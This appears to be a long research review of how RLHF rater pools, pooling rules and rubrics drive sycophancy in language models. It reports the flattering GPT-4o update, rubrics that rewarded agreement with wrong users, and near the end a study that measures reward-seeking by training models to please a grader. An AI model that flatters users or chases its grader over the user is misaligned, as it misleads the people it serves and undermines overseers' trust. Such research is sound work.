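Much of this agreement was deserved. In HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the gap was larger on valid factual claims than overall. On the yes-or-no measure the preference nearly disappears, with the preferred answer only slightly more likely than the rejected one to be the only one in the pair flagged, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters in all three pools also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged a true claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.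 They add that a dataset full of users who are right could still do harm, because a model may learn that agreement is rewarded and then agree with users who are wrong.

The rater pools differ most over users who are wrong about morals or about other people. Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer to such users by 23.4 points. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favored it by 3.4 points, and Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly the other way. Training on the Arena votes would therefore reward a model for siding with these users, while training on Community Alignment would not. The table gives no margins of error and includes any category with more than 100 comparisons, so Community Alignment's slight lean may be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain the 23.4-point preference in Chatbot Arena.

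### Raters, prompts or answers?

These figures do not isolate the raters, because the datasets also differ in prompts, answers and instructions.

About 92 percent of the HH-RLHF examples contain a factual claim, compared with 59 percent in Community Alignment, where users more often describe themselves or their relationships. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who signal that they want validation rather than feedback. But when Arena users made an invalid claim and invited criticism, the gap fell to −3.5 percent, meaning that voters preferred the answer that pushed back. The gap on such prompts was +6.7 percent in HH-RLHF and +4.1 percent in Community Alignment. Arena voters therefore seem the least inclined to favor agreement on these prompts, although they seem the most inclined to favor it in the last row of the table.

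The answers also differ. At the start of each Community Alignment conversation, one model wrote three of the four answers together, after being told to represent diverse values, and the fourth without that instruction. Answers that express different values may still side with the user to a similar degree, which would help explain why 70 percent of the pairs tied.

The raters' instructions also differed. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers looked for helpfulness, while Arena voters chose whichever answer they liked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's raters may have been thinking more about values.

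Language does not seem to be the explanation, because the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was +0.7 percent, even smaller than in the whole dataset. The American raters' preferences also varied with the kind of claim. They favored agreement by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was invalid and opposed it by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves, though each figure comes from fewer than 400 pairs.

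The comparison is good evidence that the preference for agreement varies across approval signals, but how much of that variation comes from the raters is unknown. The researchers trained no model on these datasets, so the differences show what the ratings reward, not how a model trained on them would behave.

### Judging answers to one's own questions

Arena voters judge replies to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture makes sycophancy worse. In their account, a rater may reward agreement with a false belief out of kindness or because the rater shares it. People who write prompts based on a false belief are likely to hold that belief, while many people in a separate group of raters would not.

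A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one person in five holds a certain misconception. People who hold it choose the answer that agrees with it 80 percent of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30 percent of the time, out of kindness or carelessness. If the people who wrote the mistaken prompts do the rating, they choose agreement in 80 percent of comparisons. Randomly chosen outsiders choose it in only 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 percent, so they favor correction. Outsiders don't solve the problem when the misconception is common. If four people in five hold it, outsiders still choose agreement 70 percent of the time.

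Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The dataset comparison offers only weak evidence. Chatbot Arena has by far the largest gap on invalid moral claims, as the conjecture would predict, but HH-RLHF has a larger gap overall. Community Alignment is also hard to use as a contrast because the researchers set some of the opening prompts, while the raters wrote the others and every later message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report the gap separately for the two kinds of opening prompt. Doing so would be an easy first test, although prompts that raters write themselves also cover different topics.

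*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures how people are affected when an AI model takes their side in a personal conflict. Some participants read about a conflict, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. The researchers chose at random whether the model took the participant's side. The study comes close to testing the conjecture, but a full test would require outsiders to rate the same replies.

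One drawback of using independent raters is that they may not know what the user felt or needed. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked writers which emotions they had expressed in their own texts and compared the answers with outsiders' labels. Outsiders, both human and AI, were often wrong, though human outsiders did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. The study tested emotion recognition rather than ratings of an assistant, but it suggests that even if a stranger is better at judging whether the user is right, they could be worse at judging whether an answer met the user's need.

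### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in which users' own ratings played a part is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

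OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave a fuller account. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

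Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an extreme case of people rating answers to their own prompts. The person who asked the question usually sees only one answer, with no correction to compare it with. The episode therefore fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and published no measurements of each change's effect. It also didn't say who or what supplied the primary signal.

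Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. The users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy, and the launch process included no test for it. Because the two groups disagreed, the outcome depended on whose judgment OpenAI trusted. It sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision.

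OpenAI responded by changing how it approves updates. It promised to treat personality and other behavioral problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testers, and planned an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised better automated and user tests, and fuller public notes on each update. The changes on the May list give the company's own staff more power to overrule users at launch, but none of them addresses the thumbs signal or whose approval counts in training.

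### Telling raters what to look for

If expert testers could sense something that users missed, ordinary raters might catch it too when told to look. Some alignment researchers argue that a developer could remove most of the obvious sycophancy by telling raters not to reward flattery, showing them a few good and bad answers, and including training prompts on which models tend to flatter. Raters would easily see when an answer praises a weak poem because the user wrote it, and would mark it down. On this view, human feedback has a serious problem only where raters can't recognize a bad answer even with AI help.

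Warning raters about flattery could plausibly make them reward it less, but a warning doesn't help a rater who believes a false claim. In the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues, some crowdworkers chose a well-written falsehood over a correction. A warning also doesn't help if raters can't see the bias in individual comparisons, as in the OLMo 3 data. Warned raters might even overcorrect and penalize a model for agreeing with users who are right.

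Instructions matter when the rater is an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised or lowered how often a small model agreed inappropriately by rewriting the judge's criteria. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment with human raters.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Instructions work best on people who have a stable judgment to apply, and many raters may not have one. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same thing twice and given it different scores. They used two datasets with scores out of 100. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms.

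The researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them, or 20 percent. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute most of these differences to raters who had no real preference, particularly about greetings and other content that people have few opinions about. PRISM's raters also scored several answers side by side, so an answer's score may have depended on the other answers shown with it.

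That explanation doesn't apply to PluriHarms, where people rated single prompts. PluriHarms examines 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which asked for the same thing in different words. On those three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of 281 cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

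The choice of raters matters even within a single pool. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Demographics, ideology and psychological traits did little to explain which raters were inconsistent, so a developer could not have relied on them to screen out those raters in advance.

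The link between consistency and strictness may be partly arithmetic. Someone who gives almost everything a score near 100 will look very consistent, because those scores can differ only slightly. A filter for consistency could therefore keep strict raters instead of careful ones. The study also concerns harm scores for prompts, not choices between answers, and does not show whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

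Random choices by raters would weaken a reward model's preferences without reversing them. Suppose raters with a real opinion favor one answer 75–25, and 30 percent of the pool picks at random. The pool then splits 67.5–32.5, and the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers falls from 1.10 to 0.73. The random choices weaken a preference for flattery as much as a preference for truth. An error that many raters make in the same direction is harder to deal with because it shifts the average.

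### Shared working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the work itself could cause such an error, because stress, distressing material and long hours could change what raters reward. The paper proposes an audit to test this hypothesis but includes no data on actual raters.

If a fraction f of the ratings comes from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the pooled preference moves by f × δ. In the paper's illustration, a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain shifts their choices by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53–47, which is a score difference of 0.12. Under the idealized training formula with an optimization pressure of 5, a model that initially gave the favored kind of answer 50 percent of the time would end up giving it 65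 percent of the time.

Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material, may also make similar judgments, so a large workforce would provide less information than its size suggests. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard survey formula shows that they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal the problem, because raters whose judgments shift in the same direction still agree.

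Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation and postpone practical advice, mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness. An auditor could check whether raters' preferences shift over a session, after a run of disturbing prompts, or when the rating rules change. Stable preferences after controlling for topic, model version and rules would count against the prediction.

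Evidence that distressing material strains the people who review it comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and little is public about people who compare chat answers. The most direct test is whether raters favor validating answers more as they see more distressing material, but only companies with records of each rater's work can run it. Outsiders can compare finished models, but a model's warmth may not come from strained raters, because the company may have made it warm on purpose.

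### The missing experiment

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving different groups of raters the same prompts and answers, then training a separate model on each group's choices. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

Researchers could start by asking participants to write questions on subjects people are often mistaken about. A model would write several answers to each question, some agreeing with the participant who wrote it and some correcting the error. Participants would then compare pairs of answers to their own questions and to other people's, without knowing how others had voted. The person who wrote the question and several outsiders would judge each pair, which would test the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues with the questions and answers held constant.

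The researchers would randomly assign some raters just to choose the better answer and others to read a briefing on flattery, with examples, before choosing. They could also randomize session length. They can't assign people to countries or professions, so for those comparisons they would draw random samples from each population and show them identical items.

Collecting enough ratings would be feasible. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 60–40 preference for agreement from a 55–45 one at the 5 percent significance level, a study would need about 1,500 independent judgments from each pool of raters, and more if each person gave many judgments.

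The missing experiment would need answers that differ enough to give raters a real choice. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge play a rater with one of four outlooks, such as traditional or secular, and trained models on its choices, keeping the prompts the same. When the judge chose between ordinary samples from language models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time by the judge's own standard. When the answers deliberately represented different values, the fine-tuned models won 70 to 90 percent of the time. This is the closest existing study to the missing experiment, although its raters were simulated and it tested values rather than sycophancy. The results also mean that researchers who used bland, similar answers could wrongly conclude that the choice of raters makes no difference.

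For each pool, the researchers would fit a reward model to the same number of comparisons and measure its agreement tilt. They would then train the same starting model with the same settings, repeating each run a few times because results vary by chance. The final test would use new claims, both false and true, because with only false ones, a pool that taught its model to contradict everybody would look best.

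Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts with judgments from at least ten people each. Researchers could already use these judgments to compare reward models fitted to raters from different countries. They could not use them to test how the instructions given to raters affect what is rewarded, because raters were not randomly assigned to different instructions.

The three datasets suggest that most pools of raters reward agreement with users who are right but differ over how to treat users who are wrong. This is less clear-cut than either of two other possible results. If authors and outsiders, briefed or not, all produced a tilt of similar size, the dependence would seem to come with approval itself. If the tilt disappeared among briefed outsiders, it would come from how developers choose and brief raters, which they can change.

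## Who holds control: individual raters, rule-writers and developers

A developer can change what training rewards by changing its raters. But raters in the same pool disagree, and a single model cannot satisfy them all. How much control any of them has depends on how the developer combines their ratings and how much the written criteria leave to their judgment.

### Pooling and the mix of raters

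As before, the starting model agrees with a false belief 40 percent of the time and is trained at an optimization pressure of 5. In one hypothetical pool, 70 percent of the raters are indifferent and choose the agreeing answer half the time, while the other 30 percent choose it 90 percent of the time. Together, the raters choose the agreeing answer 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 = 62 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers score ln(62/38), or 0.49, more than corrections, and training raises agreement from 40 to 88.5 percent. Most of these raters have no preference for agreement, but their choices cancel out, so the minority's preference determines the direction of training.

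If people who choose the correction seven times in ten replace the indifferent raters, the pooled preference for agreement falls to 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48 percent, and training lowers agreement to 31 percent. The raters who like agreement choose exactly as before, but the model moves in the opposite direction.

The next table keeps the correction-minded raters and varies how many of the others the developer recruits.

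| Share of raters who favor agreement | Pooled preference for agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 1% |
| 30% | 48% | 31% |
| 40% | 54% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 84% |

The direction changes when raters who favor agreement reach a third of the pool. Raising their share from 30 to 40 percent roughly doubles the final rate of agreement, and a developer might do this just by switching vendors for a tenth of its ratings. Whoever chooses the mix of raters therefore controls the direction, while a single rater has very little influence. If one person in a pool of 1,000 switches from favoring correction to favoring agreement, the final rate rises by about a quarter of a percentage point.

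*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of how pooling divides control. It proves that a model trained with pooled RLHF benefits each person, on average, exactly as much as a lottery in which one randomly drawn rater chooses the answer to each question. A rater's chance of being drawn equals their share of the judgments on that question. Someone who labels a large share of the medical comparisons therefore has a large say over medical answers, whether or not the developer intended it.

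The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed set of features, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw. It also assumes that the finished model chooses between two answers with the same probabilities as the fitted reward model, which corresponds to a pressure of 1 and an evenly split starting model in the earlier formula. Pooling alone leaves a minority with its proportional share of the answers, but stronger optimization afterward takes most of that share away.

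### Differences the reward model cannot see

Raters may have good reasons to disagree, but the reward model receives only the answers and the raters' choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model. This includes who the rater is, what they know and what instructions they received.

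Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose advice they may need to afford college.

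Suppose that 80 percent of customers each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, and the other 20 percent, the poorer students, each gain 20. Mentioning the grant then benefits customers by an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But customers still vote 80–20 against mentioning it, so the reward model scores an answer without the grant ln 4, or about 1.4, higher. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained only 1 unit each, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how much each customer gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such choices can always recover the average benefit.

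They also identify the rule that standard training follows instead. It ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the other options on average. Borda count can reject an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. Imagine that 55 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 percent rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
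|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A beats both B and C, but B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer removes C, A beats B by 55 to 45, even though no rater has changed their mind and C was nobody's first choice. The developer supplies the answers that raters compare, so it can affect which one wins without changing any ratings.

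The Borda result assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig, who point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates. A language model can produce a vast range of answers, and it changes while the developer is still collecting data. The voting analogy is more useful for showing how pooling preferences can go wrong than for predicting which answer will win.

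Sometimes the hidden difference comes from the developer's instructions. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked for the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained for helpfulness preferred the harmful answer on 52 percent of these prompts, the one trained for harmlessness on 4 percent, and the combined model on 25 percent. The harmlessness model was no use for ordinary questions, where it picked the more helpful answer only about half the time. A developer that merges the two kinds of ratings is deciding how to balance the two goals, and can do so without any discussion, through the proportions of the mix.

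A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can be a sign that raters, or their instructions, are in conflict. The developer can then judge each answer by the low end of its range. In one version, this method cut the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers from 32 to 13 percent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. It also shifts control toward whoever objects most strongly, because an answer that a minority hates will have a low bottom score. That is useful when the minority is right about a danger, but it could be a nuisance when the minority simply dislikes being corrected.

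### Raters who misreport

Raters who understand the pooling rule may gain influence by rating dishonestly. In the second pool above, the 30 percent who like agreement chose it nine times in ten. If they choose it every time, the pooled preference rises from 48 to 51 percent. Agreement then ends at 45 percent, above its starting level, whereas honest ratings would have reduced it to 31 percent.

Borda count gives raters a different incentive to misreport their preferences. In the three-answer example, the raters who prefer A could pretend to like C more than B. B would then win only 45 percent of its comparisons on average, and A would come first.

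Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem formally in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater has personal preferences over answers and cares only about how the final model behaves. Raters receive a fixed batch of comparisons, which they can answer honestly or as if they held different preferences. The developer wants the model that benefits the raters most on average. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting their preferences.

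One of their examples can be adapted to chat answers. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A offers half a unit of each, while answer B offers three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, A is worth 1 unit in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give A. But if the first rater pretends to hate warmth as much as they love detail, A appears to be worth only 0.5, and the developer trains the model to give B instead. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

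The damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method built for raters with differing preferences, one strategic rater can reduce the average benefit almost to zero when nearly the maximum was available. The rater does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that no one, including the rater, cares about. This is a worst case, and it depends on the method accepting the reported strength of each person's preferences as true. In the ordinary pool described earlier, one rater among 1,000 has far less influence.

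A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, produce a model k times worse than the best possible one. With ten raters, a developer using such a method could guarantee no more than a tenth of the achievable benefit. The proof relies on a classic theorem about elections, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

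Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, along with a margin of error. For each feature of an answer, it takes the median rater's weight rather than the average, so exaggerating an already high weight changes nothing. It then picks the model that does best under the least favorable estimates within the margins of error. A rater can gain less by lying as they label more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the full range of ways the model could behave.

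Pooling by the median would have changed the results of the worked example. Leaving aside the margins of error, the median rater in the first pool is indifferent, so agreement would stay at 40 percent instead of rising to 88.5. In the second pool, the median rater chooses correction seven times in ten, so agreement would fall to 1 percent instead of 31. The raters and their choices are the same under both rules, so the developer can also control the outcome by choosing the pooling rule.

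The method has drawbacks. A developer has to track who gave each rating and collect many ratings from each person. The guaranteed limit on lost benefit includes a term that grows with the number of raters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons each of them labels. With four times as many raters, each would have to label 16 times as many comparisons to keep that term from growing. The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behavior independently, which seems unlikely for a chatbot. And a median ignores how strongly raters feel, even when they report it sincerely. In the Pell Grant example, it would produce the result preferred by the richer 80 percent, however much the other students needed the information.

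Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude, more reassuringly, that nobody gains by exaggerating under ordinary pooling if every rater always picks the answer they prefer. Pooled RLHF then amounts to a separate vote on each pair of answers, and raters who already give their preferred answer their full vote can't add to it. The 30 percent in the earlier example gained only because they chose the correction one time in ten when honest, which left them room to exaggerate. The protection is approximate when raters are noisy, and the proof covers choices between two answers at a time, not the optimization that comes afterward.

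The separate votes still give poor results when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. In theory, the loss of average benefit then has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the chat answers in Community Alignment. They found that it did not generally arise and that the loss was limited in all four cases.

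Individual raters can lose out even when average losses are low. Among the 2,387 Community Alignment raters that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyzed, pooled RLHF left some worse off than if the model had picked between the answers at random. A developer can prevent this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum benefit, giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. This lowers the average benefit, mostly because of the protection given to a small number of people with unusual preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights and minimums concentrates power in whoever makes the choice. They add that ordinary RLHF already involves such a choice, through which raters are included in the pool.

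None of this work found real raters misreporting. Paid raters whose ratings the developer checks have little reason to misreport, since they could lose their jobs sooner than they could shift the model. Users who click on feedback buttons have less to lose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that feedback from a single user can change a model's behavior for everyone else.

### Control by rubric

A developer can avoid many of these problems by having an AI judge apply written rules, though someone still has to write them. The developer then doesn't need to balance a pool of raters or worry that they will misreport. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis of sycophancy supports this approach, because feedback based on explicit rules or oversight by models need not inherit the biases of human raters.

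Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much the wording of the rules matters. They started with 3,602 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with an AI assistant. They screened these with a language model and selected 20, such as empathy, courtesy and mentorship, that sounded desirable but seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value, in response to a request that did not mention sycophancy. Each rubric had a counterpart that told the judge to prioritize the opposite.

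The supportiveness rubric defined the best answers as those that "encourage the user, validate their views, and avoid expressing doubt or uncertainty", and instructed the judge to penalize answers that challenged the user's position. The social harmony rubric favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The counterpart to the supportiveness rubric called for honest, critical assessment and penalized false encouragement.

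The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on each of the 40 rubrics, and another copy with a neutral judge. Each copy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a larger model scored them from 1 to 5 against the rubric. After 1,000 training steps, they gave every copy the same test messages and used their two-step grader to count inappropriate agreement.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
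|---|---|
| Value emphasized (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

The average gap between emphasized and suppressed rubrics was 2.95 percentage points, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

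Compared with the neutral judge, the emphasized rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by only about 2 points, a small effect for such blunt instructions. Longer training might have produced a larger effect, though a single small model is a weak basis for guessing how much larger. Calling the result a side effect also understates the rubrics' role, because a judge that follows the supportiveness rubric is applying it as written. The surprising step came earlier, when a model asked to define supportiveness defined it as not challenging people.

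When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, the effect depended on which value was emphasized. Emphasizing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing intellectual objectivity or realistic expectations reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can teach sycophancy without naming it, but it does not show that rubrics usually do so.

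The experiment is most informative about control because no human rated an answer during training. The researchers chose the values, one model turned them into criteria, and another applied the criteria. A developer working this way could lose track of what it was rewarding even though every instruction was in writing, but it could at least read the criteria. Anyone who reads the supportiveness rubric can see the problem and fix it quickly, whereas finding a rater pool's preference for agreement requires statistical analysis.

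The advantage holds only for what is in the rubric. An AI judge also has habits from its own training, and editing the rubric may not remove them. In the OLMo 3 data, a large model's answers passed on such a habit without any rubric. Replacing human raters with AI feedback moves the hidden preferences from the raters to the AI and gives more of the visible control to whoever writes the criteria.

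Laboratories do write criteria against seeking approval. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid sycophancy and says that the model's sense of security should not depend on approval. Such a document sets an aim for training, but the supportiveness rubric shows how much can change when a person or a model turns an aim into scoring instructions.

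### Are raters just the developer's instruments?

On one view, raters never had control. The developer recruits them, tells them what to look for, decides how much each rating counts and throws out the ratings it distrusts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls this role "extension", because raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. A rater who departs from that judgment has made a mistake, and the developer has no reason to defer to the rating.

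Coyne contrasts extension with two other roles. Raters can provide evidence about facts, such as whether an answer is true, or about what a community thinks. They can also have authority, meaning their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the developer thinks they are wrong. A developer that wants an extension of itself should pick people who think as it does and test them against its own answers. One that wants factual evidence should pick experts. One that wants to know what the public thinks, or to give the public a say, needs a representative sample and should expect its members to disagree.

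Practice often looks like extension. OpenAI screened early raters by how well they agreed with one another, and Microsoft lets its written safety policy override the reward model. Lodoen and Orchard describe another project that relied on a "super group" of raters who had agreed closely with experts. Discarding raters can also have large effects, as it did when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered harm ratings for consistency, so whoever chooses the filter can change many verdicts without openly overruling any of them.

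This also makes it misleading to say the model learns what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining the contractors' preferences, not those of society. According to Lodoen and Orchard, about half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while Anthropic's were mostly white.

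But a developer can overrule a preference among raters only if it notices it. Suppose it checks 100 comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers and finds that raters chose agreement 56 times. Chance alone would often produce a split that uneven, so the developer would have little reason to act. If the preference is real, though, strong training will still amplify it, as in the earlier 56–44 example. Checking 1,000 comparisons would probably reveal the bias, but only if the developer had thought to look for agreement.

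The usual quality checks can increase the influence of biases that most raters share. Screening raters by how well they agree with one another removes people with unusual habits. If most raters are a little too kind to users who are wrong, the strict minority will look unreliable. Comparing raters' answers with the developer's own is better, but it can't reveal a bias that the developer's staff share.

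Written instructions also leave gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater can be consistent, so a consistency test would pass all three. If most of a pool reads the word as supportive, the model will learn to be supportive, even though the developer never decided on that and no rater set out to impose it. Users are even less able to notice this. Lodoen and Orchard argue that a chatbot's answers seem to have no author, which hides the raters' assumptions about language and good manners from users.

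The instrument view is right that only the developer could win an open disagreement with its raters, because it can replace them. The view explains less well where a model's behavior comes from, because developers and raters never disagreed about much of that behavior. Raters' shared habits have their strongest effect where the developer has no opinion, test or written rule. Those habits give raters influence, but it is hard to call that influence control when the raters don't know they have it and couldn't use it to get a different result.

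Coyne's authority role would give raters more than influence. He imagines a random, representative panel acting as a "mini-legislature", whose decisions would give the developer reason to change the model even when it disagreed with them. One objection is that the developer sets up the panel and writes its questions. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison works only if the developer does the same. A company that can reweight the panel, reword the question or drop inconsistent members after seeing the results still controls the outcome. For the panel to have control, the developer would have to fix all of those choices in advance and then train on the panel's verdicts, including those it disliked.

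## Whose approval the trained model follows

Once training ends, raters can no longer shape the model through their ratings. But if the finished model's behavior depends on what it believes its approvers want, anyone who can change those beliefs can steer it, including people who never rated an answer.

Ordinary behavior doesn't reveal whether a model depends on such beliefs, because code written to help the user and code written to please the grader look the same until the user and the grader want different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

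### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preference through further training, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and academic papers that treat an invented fact as true, and the model under study trains on them as ordinary text. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe it, or might recognize a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. The documents describe only what someone rewards or prefers and never show an AI model acting on it, because the model under study might then imitate what it read.

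Most of the tests used choices of coding style that have no right answer. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop, for example, or with a compact one-line expression called a comprehension. For that choice, the experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers make two copies of a model.
2. They train copy A on about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions, mixed with as many in which a rival authority prefers loops.
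3. They train copy B on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The grader in these documents is the automatic program that scores code in OpenAI's training. The rival is either the worldwide community of people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented European Union law, which the researchers expected to matter little to a model writing code. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as a difference between two rates:

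grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the rival doesn't − rate of f when the rival wants f and the grader doesn't

Here f is the feature being counted. If copy A uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and copy B 20 percent, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favor. If the model followed the rival instead, the rates could be 20 and 80 percent, for a gap of −60. The gap measures relative influence, so a gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both authorities or that both influence it equally.

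The experiment includes a rival authority because a model might adopt the grader's style to please someone else. In a pilot with only one authority per model, the researchers taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions to please them. Documents that give the rival the opposite preference largely prevent this inference.

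The researchers use log-odds to average over styles and tasks because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. A rise from 2 to 10 percent and a rise from 46 to 54 percent are both 8 points, but the first is a rise of 1.7 in log-odds and the second is 0.3.

### Models built to please one party

To check the method, the researchers needed models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, another to please users, and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they prompted the model to act for the chosen party in workspaces where the three parties wanted different things, and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the model's reasoning in those runs to present the loyalty as its own, and trained on the edited runs.

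On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the method still identified the right party for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

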